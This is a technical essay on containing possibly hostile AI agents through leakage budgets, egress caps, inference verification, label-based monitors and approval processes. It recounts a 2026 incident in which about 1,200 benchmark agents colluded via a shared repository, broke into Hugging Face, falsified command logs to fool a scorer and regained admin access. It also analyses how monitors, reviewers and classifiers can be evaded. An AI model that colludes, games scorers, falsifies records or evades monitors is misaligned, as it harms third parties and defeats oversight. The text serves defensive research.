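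A safe amount to deduct from the leakage budget for each message is the base-2 logarithm of the number of messages the agent could have sent. At 8 bits per byte, a budget of 128 bits allows only 16 bytes of free text, but it allows 18 replies on the finance agent's payment form. A strict budget for a small secret is therefore practical only if the agent uses fixed forms.

Separate accounts also let a hostile model split a secret among several destinations, which may all belong to the same person. An operator can prevent this by adding one account per secret, shared across all destinations and all copies of the agent with access to that secret.

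### Caps on outgoing data

Model weights are so large that even a generous limit on outgoing data can protect them. As Rinberg and colleagues point out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. At one gigabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take 1,000 days to copy out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) credits the idea to a 2024 proposal by Greenblatt, which relies on a model's weights being much larger than the text it produces.

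Compression weakens this protection, and Brown and colleagues estimate that it could shorten a theft from months to days. They recommend setting the cap no higher than legitimate traffic requires. They estimate that a typical user receives about 240,000 bits of text a day and that one image a day raises this to about 12 million bits, so a server that sends only text can have a cap about 50 times lower. If a service also produces images or speech, they suggest running the language model on separate servers and limiting traffic between those servers and the rest of the service.

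Operators can also compress legitimate answers so that they fit under a tighter cap. Rinberg and colleagues reduced answers to about 3% of their original size by asking the model for a concise version and then compressing it. They warn that a thief could use the same methods to extract more proprietary information under the same cap.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. They were among more than 100 security controls the company introduced around the release of Claude Opus 4. The system can block unusually heavy traffic that suggests someone is stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to lower the limits until stealing the weights undetected becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has broken into much of its network. The announcement gives no figures for the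 limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Developing the controls had the side benefit of making Anthropic find out how data was leaving its systems.

A cap works equally well against an outside thief and a model trying to copy itself, as long as neither can change the equipment that enforces it. Anthropic designed its controls mainly for sophisticated non-state attackers. Security researchers often describe such goals using five levels from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as follows.

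| Security level | Attacks that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of these institutions |

A hostile model doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. It works from inside, like the insiders in SL3, but its hacking skills could be closer to those of the attackers in SL4 or SL5. The levels in the 2024 report also concern model weights, which are large files. A later RAND report extends the levels to algorithmic insights, which can leak through something as limited as a conversation, so a cap measured in gigabytes doesn't protect them.

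### Re-running the model to catch a tampered server

Even under a tight cap, a compromised server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose catching this with *inference verification*, in which a trusted machine repeats the model's calculation and compares the results.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a random number then determines which one it uses. All the random numbers come from a starting value called the *seed*. With the same model, input and seed, the trusted machine should therefore choose the same tokens. The check works as follows:

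1. A secure log records each input, answer and seed.
2. The trusted machine picks a random sample of answers, which the attacker can't predict.
3. It runs the model on each of these answers and works out which token the seed should have produced at every position.
4. It compares these tokens with those the server sent and flags differences that are unlikely to be accidental.

Some differences arise by accident because computers round the results of long calculations. The rounding depends on the order of the steps, which can vary with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens had more than one plausible choice. The trusted machine has to accept all of these choices, so an attacker can still hide data by choosing among them.

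If the machine would accept any of aₜ tokens at position t, an answer can carry at most

Σₜ log₂ aₜ bits

Positions with only one acceptable token contribute nothing, and the limit holds for any method of hiding data in the choice of tokens.

Checking an answer takes much less compute than writing it, because the trusted machine already has the whole text and can process every position at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times as efficient. It also only needs to check a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

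On the open-weight model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method reduced the information an attacker could extract to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, which would make a theft more than 200 times slower. A server that could choose every token freely could send about 16 bits per token, so 0.5% is roughly 0.08 bits per token. At that rate, sending a 256-bit key would still take only about 3,200 tokens.

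The paper is inconsistent about how often the method flags honest tokens. Its abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. In answers of 500 tokens, a 1% rate would mean up to five false flags per answer, and a 0.01% rate would mean about one in every 20 answers. The paper's graphs show the rate in per cent, which makes the lower figure more likely.

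A similar problem affects the paper's example of a one-terabyte model on a server that sends "1000Gb" a day. The paper says that verification would extend the theft from about one day to more than 200. This is correct if "Gb" means gigabytes. It normally means gigabits, in which case the theft would take eight days without verification and more than 1,600 with it. The slowdown factor is the same in both cases.

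This assumes that the log and the trusted machine are secure and that the attacker can't signal through timing. The trusted machine also has a copy of the weights, so it could become a route for stealing them. But it only needs to report whether an answer passed, so its outgoing connection can be extremely slow.

### Adding up weak evidence

A patient attacker can change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, therefore combine the evidence from many answers. They first measure how often honest answers contain a difference that would be hard to explain by rounding. The monitor then keeps a score that starts at 1. After each answer, it multiplies the score by

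1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ determines how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers.

For example, suppose q is 10% and λ is 5, the highest value the method allows in this case. An answer with a suspicious difference multiplies the score by 5.5, and any other answer halves it. If the server is honest and exactly 10% of its answers contain such a difference, the average factor is

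0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. If tampering raises the share to half of all answers, the average factor is 3. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, which use different definitions of a suspicious difference, and raises an alarm at 200.

The chance that an honest server's score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing for errors in the initial measurements, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. The guarantee holds only while the users' requests, the model and the server software stay similar to those in the initial measurements, so an operator may have to repeat the measurements after an update.

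Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested streams of 250 answers from four models. An attacker who didn't know the seed couldn't tell which changes would pass as rounding errors, and the monitor caught every such attack after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could imitate rounding errors much better. The table gives the highest leak rate tested with this attacker for each model except Qwen3-32B, where the monitor already caught every attack at a lower rate.

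| Attacker | Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the seed | All four models | 0.10 to 0.18 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0357 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-32B | 0.0258 | 100% |
| Knows the seed | OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0464 | 1.7% |
| Knows the seed | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0304 | 0% |

The last two models produced more accidental differences, which made the attacker's deliberate ones harder to detect. Operators can make detection much easier by generating the random numbers on a separate machine, so that a tampered server receives the seed only after it has committed to a token.

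For comparison, the researchers also tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' method classed as dangerous. This rule flagged almost every honest stream and missed the attackers who didn't know the seed. A stream of 250 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contains about 70,000 tokens, so even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag about seven of them. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine flags, so the comparison shows the weakness of this alarm rule rather than of their whole approach.

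At 0.0304 bits per token, the undetected attack on Qwen3-30B-A3B could have leaked about 2,100 bits over 250 answers. Leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of average length. One server that writes a billion tokens a day would take about 720 years to leak a terabyte of weights, or seven years with hundredfold compression, though several tampered servers leaking in parallel could shorten that. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such low rates may protect weights but don't protect small secrets.

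### When the model itself is hostile

Inference verification can detect a tampered server but not a model that leaks on purpose. If a hostile model hides the sales figures in an e-mail, the trusted machine reruns that model with the same input and seed and gets the same e-mail, so the tokens all match. Rinberg and colleagues state this limit in a footnote that excludes attacks in which revealing the weights is the model's "intended behavior".

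Verification can still help if a hostile model tries to steal its own weights, which it normally can't read, by breaking into the servers it runs on and changing how they choose tokens. But if an agent could open the weight files with a tool, their contents would become part of its input, and it could copy pieces of them into answers that would pass verification. The operator therefore also has to keep the weight files out of the agent's reach and cap outgoing traffic.

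## Several instances and the infrastructure they share

Proofs and tests of information flow control usually concern one agent, but a company may run thousands of copies of the same model at once. The copies read the same files, install software from the same servers and write to the same project folders, so together they can leak a secret even if each copy obeys its own rules.

Suppose a finance agent reads the sales figures, and its label check stops it from writing to suppliers. It saves a note about the figures in a shared folder, which stores the text but not the label. A second agent, which answers suppliers' e-mails, opens the note. Both agents' checks work correctly on the labels they have, but the second check treats the unlabeled note as public, so the second agent can send the figures to anyone.

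Daryl McCullough described this problem in the late 1980s, when he showed that two systems can each satisfy a version of noninterference even though the system formed by connecting them violates it.

Measurements of leakage don't always add up either. Let S be a random 256-bit key, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be messages from two agents. It is possible that

I(S; Y₁) = 0, I(S; Y₂) = 0 and I(S; Y₁, Y₂) = 256 bits

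Two agents can each send a message that alone reveals nothing about a key, while anyone who has both messages can reconstruct it. Cryptographers use this property to divide a key among several custodians. A monitor that examined each agent's traffic separately would find no trace of the key. Limits based on the number of possible messages are safer because they add up across agents just as they do across one agent's steps, even if the agents cooperate.

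### Labels on stored data and messages

To prevent the leak through the shared folder, the storage system has to keep each file's label, as FIDES does for a single agent, and apply it to every agent that opens the file. The same rule has to cover notes, caches, summaries and messages between agents. It also has to cover an object's name and existence, which can leak information, as Saltzer noticed in 1975. The monitor must attach the labels itself, because a hostile model could mark everything it writes as public.

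Checks need to continue after the first access. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that a cached result can outlast an agent's permission to read the source. An agent can also keep working after the agent that gave it the task has changed its plan.

Most of the work they describe on delegation is about how agents pass permissions to each other. Two industry standards, the Model Context Protocol and the Agent-to-Agent protocol, cover how agents and tools prove their identity and what broad permissions they have. Research systems control permissions more precisely. AIP uses a signed credential to tie each permission to a specific call, and CAPMAS uses tokens that an agent can restrict but not expand before passing them on. VERA can withdraw permission from one chain of delegation without affecting others.

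Such a token limits what the second agent may do, but a label is still needed to record who may read the text that agent received. The first agent's monitor could sign the text and its label together, and the second agent's monitor could verify the signature before applying the label.

Different systems may also use the same label differently. "Finance" might mean 12 people at one company and 40 at another. If f translates labels from the first system to the second, and R(L) is the set of people who may read data with the label L, a safe translation requires

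R(f(L)) ⊆ R(L)

A label with no equivalent in the receiving system should become one that lets nobody read the data. Zhou and Zhang likewise argue that restrictions must keep their meaning across systems. They note that systems for tracking flows between agents depend on accurate labels and records of where data came from.

### A common leakage budget

If each of 1,200 agents is allowed to leak one bit about a secret, together they can leak 1,200 bits, enough for four 256-bit keys. A single leakage limit for each secret, shared by all agents, prevents this, just as it stops a model from splitting a leak among several destinations.

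A shared account is harder to run than separate ones because agents work at the same time. If seven bits remain, two agents can each check the balance, find that it covers a seven-bit message, and send 14 bits in total. To prevent this, the monitor has to reserve the bits before a message leaves and process reservations one at a time. Zhou and Zhang mention a similar condition for Bounded Agents, a system that tracks budgets and forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that it decides on actions one at a time.

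The operator could instead divide the budget in advance, so that the individual allowances b₁, …, b_N satisfy

b₁ + … + b_N ≤ B

If 1,200 agents share an allowance of 128 bits, each gets about 0.11 bits on average, which isn't enough for one yes-or-no answer. Giving the secret to very few agents is much more practical. The account must also include any agent that learned the secret from another agent's note, which is possible only if the note kept its label.

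### Copies as readers and reviewers

Many agent systems use a second model to read untrusted text or approve risky actions, and the easiest choice is another copy of the planner. Using a copy is risky if the model is hostile, because both copies may try to leak the same data.

Limiting the form of an answer still works in this case. If the planner asks a quarantined copy whether an e-mail contains a meeting request, the copy might base its answer on a password in the e-mail instead. The operator therefore can't trust the answer, but a yes-or-no answer still carries at most one bit.

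An approving model has no comparable limit. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of leaks would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, they miss 10%, and if they collude with the planner, they may let through every leak that matters. A fixed program, a human, or a model from a different developer with different training would be a safer reviewer. A fresh copy of the planner that hasn't seen the planner's conversation is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes, but it has the same weights and perhaps the same aims.

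### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of supposedly isolated agents working together. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it.

On 7 July, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately but let them install software from the same package repository. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents assigned these programs searched for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the repository.

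On 8 July, one agent started what became the main message board there. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They used credentials that one agent had found exposed on the internet, ran their own programs on the company's servers, and obtained private data.

METR inferred that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to calculate the flags, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 showed interest in the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

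This was unsanctioned communication and an intrusion into another company's systems. It was not a case of a model stealing its own weights.

The agents cooperated without any prior agreement. They often understood terse messages that seemed to lack necessary context. The investigators suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models with similar tasks. At least two agents apparently invented personal mailboxes independently. This makes it more plausible that copies of a hostile model could settle on a shared convention, although these agents wrote openly rather than hiding messages in innocent text.

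Ending a run didn't erase what an agent had learned. The agent that started the board sent its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. An operator therefore can't count on each copy to pursue only its own score.

The incident also provides evidence about whether copies of a model can review each other. When one agent asked the board whether it should e-mail the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea, and the first complied. But over 90% of the agents already on the board when the attack began joined the attack. The investigators' search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, so using a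 different model from the same company may not make a reviewer independent.

METR faced this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts for its own investigation, many of them millions of tokens long. Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. A second Sol analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the message board had approved the change. The investigators found no specific lie by Sol but couldn't rule one out.

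### Applying the shared resource matrix

Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, published in 1983, is a systematic way to look for channels like the message board. The analyst lists every attribute of every shared resource and marks which operations can alter it and which can observe it. A storage channel is possible if the sender can alter an attribute, the receiver can observe it, and the two can take turns. A timing channel also requires something both can use as a clock.

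The following simplified version lists who can alter and observe each attribute, based on METR's description of the package repository.

| Attribute | Who could alter it | Who could observe it | Where a label rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of cache entries | Agents that could install packages | Other agents | When an agent creates an entry |
| Descriptive fields on entries | Some agents | Other agents | When an agent edits a field |
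| Contents of cached files | Some agents, through manipulation | Agents that fetched the file | When an agent adds or replaces a file |
| Traces of earlier requests | Any agent that made a request | Other agents | When an agent makes a request |
| Speed and availability | Any agent that made many requests | All agents | None |

The last row is realistic, because heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July. An analyst also has to look for indirect effects. For example, if a full cache deleted its oldest entries, the amount one agent stored would affect what other agents could still find.

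The matrix helps explain why OpenAI's first repair didn't work. In June, agents had gained administrator access to the repository and were already using it to exchange messages. After the outage, OpenAI addressed the flaw that had given them this access and switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents were communicating there again. They no longer had administrator rights, but ordinary permissions still let them create entries that other agents could see.

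Labels on secret documents wouldn't have stopped them. The first message on the main board asked for help with an impossible task and contained nothing confidential, and the Hugging Face credentials came from the public internet. To block the messages, the operator would have had to treat everything an agent wrote as confidential from the other agents. If Rᵢ contains only agent i and the operator, and S is everyone who can see the cache, then

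S ⊄ Rᵢ

and the permitted-flow rule rejects the entry. Strictly applied, it would also reject an ordinary request for a package, because the request leaves a trace that others can see. The agents would then be unable to install anything.

The better solution is to change the repository. It could offer a fixed, read-only set of approved packages and hide the record of requests, or give each agent a private cache. Speed would still need a separate fix, such as reserving a share of the server's capacity for each agent. The matrix covers only the resources someone thought to list. During the incident, agents also shared files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face.

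### When the monitor is the target

The guarantees of a reference monitor such as KAIROS's depend on the trusted computing base. If the flow rules hold whenever that base is intact, then

P(violation) ≤ P(compromise of the trusted computing base)

Many copies make a compromise more likely. Suppose each agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking the monitor during its run. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents succeeds is

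1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 70%

Copies tend to try the same things, so the true figure could be lower. But once one agent succeeds, it can tell the others.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified their records through the software that carried out their commands. They wanted to fool the scorer by making the record show one command while a different one ran. On the afternoon of 9 July, one agent shared a way to falsify part of a command's output, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had altered their records. Later methods could replace the command entirely. METR found clear evidence of falsified commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined. These falsifications were all small tests and easy to recognise, but the investigators couldn't exclude subtler cases.

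False records undermine information flow control as well as investigations. If a policy engine approves a harmless command and the compromised software then runs a different one, the approval offers no protection. A monitor that checks what actually leaves the machine is harder to circumvent, provided it runs somewhere the agent hasn't reached.

The records were still partly reliable. To prepare a false entry, agents had to take earlier actions that appeared in the transcript, and the method didn't let them receive information that the transcript left out. Many agents also tried to erase earlier entries. They could edit log files on their own machines, but OpenAI kept the real transcripts elsewhere, and METR found no successful change to past entries up to 13 July. Keeping the transcripts outside the agents' machines therefore protected past entries but couldn't ensure that new ones were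 true.

By 13 July, agents had regained administrator access to the repository, which may have let them change any labels stored there. OpenAI reported further compromises of its own infrastructure over the following days.

### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) suggests that ordinary company security wouldn't keep a hostile model away from the monitor. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and, unlike an earlier test network, no weakness planted by the institute for models to find. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

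The test conditions limit what can be concluded from this result. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off and had no internet access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences, but nobody was watching it or responding to attacks. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although the models had no login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

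Some of these conditions matter less for containment than for outside attacks. An agent working inside a company already has some internal access, and an operator who assumes a hostile model can't rely on its trained refusals. The lack of human defenders matters more, because a median attack of 15 hours would give a security team time to notice, unless the attacker had also altered the records the team was reading.

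A company network has far more places to attack than a small, purpose-built monitor, so the result doesn't show that a model could break such a monitor. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. The evaluation covers the older of the two Astra models.

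OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. By OpenAI's definition, such a model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Thesis9 reports that UK AISI considers its results evidence for the second ability. The institute also describes these results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. An operator who uses models this strong should therefore expect capable attacks on the monitor.

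### Proofs, smaller monitors and separate machines

Formal verification offers the strongest assurance about a monitor's code. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a computer-checked proof that this code meets its specification. The proof and its tools took about 20 person-years. A later proof showed that seL4 can enforce information flow rules, but that proof did not cover timing channels.

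Such a proof rules out whole classes of programming errors that an attacker might otherwise exploit, however clever the model is. But it assumes that the hardware works as described. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let one program infer another's data even if the software contained no mistakes. A proof also doesn't show that the operator labelled the data correctly. The computer-checked proof for the LLMbda calculus has similar limits, since it covers the program that calls the model but not the hardware that program runs on.

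Shrinking the trusted computing base makes verification more feasible and helps even without a proof. Suppose software has one exploitable flaw per 10,000 lines. A monitor of 10,000 lines would have one on average, while an operating system of 10 million lines would have 1,000. The monitor's smaller size helps only if it doesn't depend on the larger system. A short program that compares labels is little use if the agent can take over the operating system the program runs on or the database that stores the labels.

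Physical separation removes some of these dependencies. If the monitor has its own computer, a flaw in the agent's machine doesn't automatically expose the monitor, and the two can't signal through a shared processor or memory. An operator can send one-way data through a *data diode*, a link with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so no software flaw can make it transmit backwards. However, an agent that needs software, approvals or answers from the other side needs a second connection, which the monitor has to guard.

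Giving each of tens of thousands of agents its own hardware would be expensive. An operator can save money by grouping agents by the secrets they handle and letting no two groups share writable storage. Copies in the same group could still cooperate, but none would have access to another group's secrets.

The UK AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and changed its setup after its agents acted against real people in July. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs the tests. The institute resumed most evaluations around the start of October.

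Of these measures, physical separation is probably the most useful against a model that is good at finding software flaws. Verification is most worthwhile for the small monitor that guards the remaining connections. Neither measure prevents a leak through the finance agent's permitted replies to suppliers.

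## Who may release information, and what strictness costs

A supplier who asks when the company will pay an invoice should get an answer, although the date comes from confidential accounts. Strict noninterference would prevent the finance agent from ever sending it. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give other examples of systems that have to reveal something about a secret. A statistics office publishes the average of confidential salaries, and even a failed log-in reveals that one password is wrong. Every such system needs declassification, and someone or something has to authorise lowering the label.

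### Four questions about a release

Sabelfeld and Sands sort declassification rules by whether they govern what a system releases, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, or when. For the finance agent's replies to suppliers, the answers might look like this.

| Question | Possible rule | Risk without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| What? | The payment date of the supplier's own invoice | The reply reveals other invoices |
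| Who? | The accounts manager | The agent authorises its own releases |
| Where? | Only the program that fills in the payment form | Any tool can become an exit |
| When? | After the manager has approved the invoice | The supplier learns of a decision before it is final |

A rule that answers only one of these questions can fail badly. Suppose a shop may record four digits of a customer's credit card number with each purchase, but no rule specifies who picks the digits. An attacker who can pick them can ask for four different digits each time and have all 16 after four purchases, without any release breaking the rule about what the shop may reveal.

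### Robust declassification

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, proposed a standard for the "who" question. An attacker must not be able to influence what a system releases or whether it releases anything. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, illustrate it with a short program, in which z is secret and x and y are public:

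```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

If an attacker can change x, the attacker decides whether the release happens. If the attacker can copy a different secret into z, the program releases a secret its designer never intended to release. The declassification is robust only if the attacker can do neither.

To state this generally, let P[a] be a program whose untrusted parts run the attacker's code a, and let s₁ and s₂ be two starting states that differ only in their secrets. Write ≈ when the attacker sees no difference between two results. Leaving aside runs that never finish, robustness requires that, for all a and a′,

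if P[a](s₁) ≈ P[a](s₂), then P[a′](s₁) ≈ P[a′](s₂)

In other words, an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches it.

A hostile planner is untrusted code, so it takes the place of *a* in the condition. Suppose sales rose in s₁ and fell in s₂, and the agent must tell a supplier a payment date. An honest planner writes the same e-mail in both cases. A hostile one chooses between two acceptable wordings according to the sales figures, so the supplier receives different e-mails and the condition fails. It also fails if the text is fixed and the planner chooses only when to send it, because that choice can depend on the figures too. FIDES's trusted-action rule counts as robust only because its designers treat the planner as trusted.

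To satisfy the condition, a person has to decide in advance what is released and when. For example, whenever a supplier's request arrives, a fixed program could look up the invoice and reply with the date. The planner must also be unable to change that date in the accounts, since it could use the field to send something else. Integrity labels, which otherwise do little against a hostile planner, help here if they mark everything the planner writes as untrusted.

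Myers and colleagues found full robustness too restrictive for many useful systems. Their weaker version, *qualified robustness*, lets a program endorse untrusted data and then use it in decisions about a release. It treats an endorsed value as if it could have been anything, so it doesn't limit what an attacker put there. Sabelfeld and Sands list qualified robustness among the definitions under which a permitted release can mask another leak. A manager who approves an e-mail that the planner drafted is endorsing it in this sense. The approval may be reasonable, but it doesn't limit what the wording conveys.

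### Fixed rules as approvers

A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same message every time, and a planner can't change that answer by arguing. The payment form from the finance example works this way. But a rule can't account for messages its author didn't foresee, so somebody has to write many rules or accept many wrong refusals.

People tend to write rules that are too broad or have no effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule letting some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python program, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

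Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied the opposite problem. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them anyway.

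Participants who set standing rules blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, while those who judged every action blocked 60%. When an "ask" rule referred an unrequested action to the participant who had written the rule, that participant approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for those who judged every action. People may have relaxed once they had set up rules, but the study can't establish this, because some participants joined the rules group without random assignment and their own rules determined which prompts they saw.

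### People as approvers

People can judge context that no rule anticipates. For example, a manager may know that one supplier is a competitor's subsidiary. But agents ask for permission so often that people stop reading the requests, a problem known as *approval fatigue*.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. In a more informative controlled experiment, researchers replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than they would on their own projects, and Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic alternative. Even so, the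 low refusal rate early in a session suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem.

Uninformative prompts are another part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging or exposing files. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. People are much more critical when the question is meaningful. Claude Code's users, for example, reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

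Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then tires. The safest policy referred 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Referring every action let 57% through. The reviewer's behavior was assumed, and the numbers would be different for real people. But a hostile planner can generate harmless requests to tire the reviewer, so the operator should limit how many requests one agent may make.

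A refusal may also achieve less than the person expects. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several requests. The agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the intended boundary. A label check handles this better because it can block the same data from reaching that recipient through any labelled tool.

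Even a well-rested reviewer can't detect information that the planner hides in its choice among acceptable sentences. People are therefore most useful for deciding whether a recipient should get a certain kind of information. If the exact wording could carry a valuable secret, the reviewer should write the message instead of approving the planner's draft.

### A separate model as approver

A model can review every action without getting tired. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier tool calls, so the agent can't win approval with a persuasive justification. A fast first stage wrongly flags 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, reducing the share to 0.4%.

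The table shows the share of dangerous or unrequested actions that each approver allowed. The tests differ in difficulty, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Approver | Test | Share let through |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions | 86.4% |
| Anthropic's classifier | The same commands | 11% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | 17% |
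| Anthropic's classifier | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic's classifier, after improvements | Attacks designed by Apollo Research | 7% |
| Yan's participants, judging every action | Seven unrequested actions each | 40% |

The classifier did far better than the testers, and it has stopped real leaks. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real actions, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to.

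Anthropic includes misaligned models in the threats it considers, but it tuned the classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. A hostile planner would choose its actions with the classifier in mind. It could also try more than once. After a block, the agent looks for another approach, and the system turns to a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If every attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed with probability

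1 − 0.943³ ≈ 16% in three attempts

1 − 0.943²⁰ ≈ 69% in 20 attempts

Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why the number of permitted retries matters. One blocked attempt to send out a valuable secret should be sufficient reason to stop an agent that might be hostile.

A reviewing model that shares the planner's weights or aims may favour the planner. Adding a human may not fix a weak approval process either. In Yan's experiment, the reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time.

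#### Judging what a message reveals

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use a separate model for declassification. Their system, FLOWSEAL, records who owns each sensitive item and which items the agent has read. Code outside the agent intercepts every attempt to write or share something, allowing messages to approved recipients and blocking messages to forbidden ones. If the recipient is unknown, the code passes the protected items and the proposed message to an isolated model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked".

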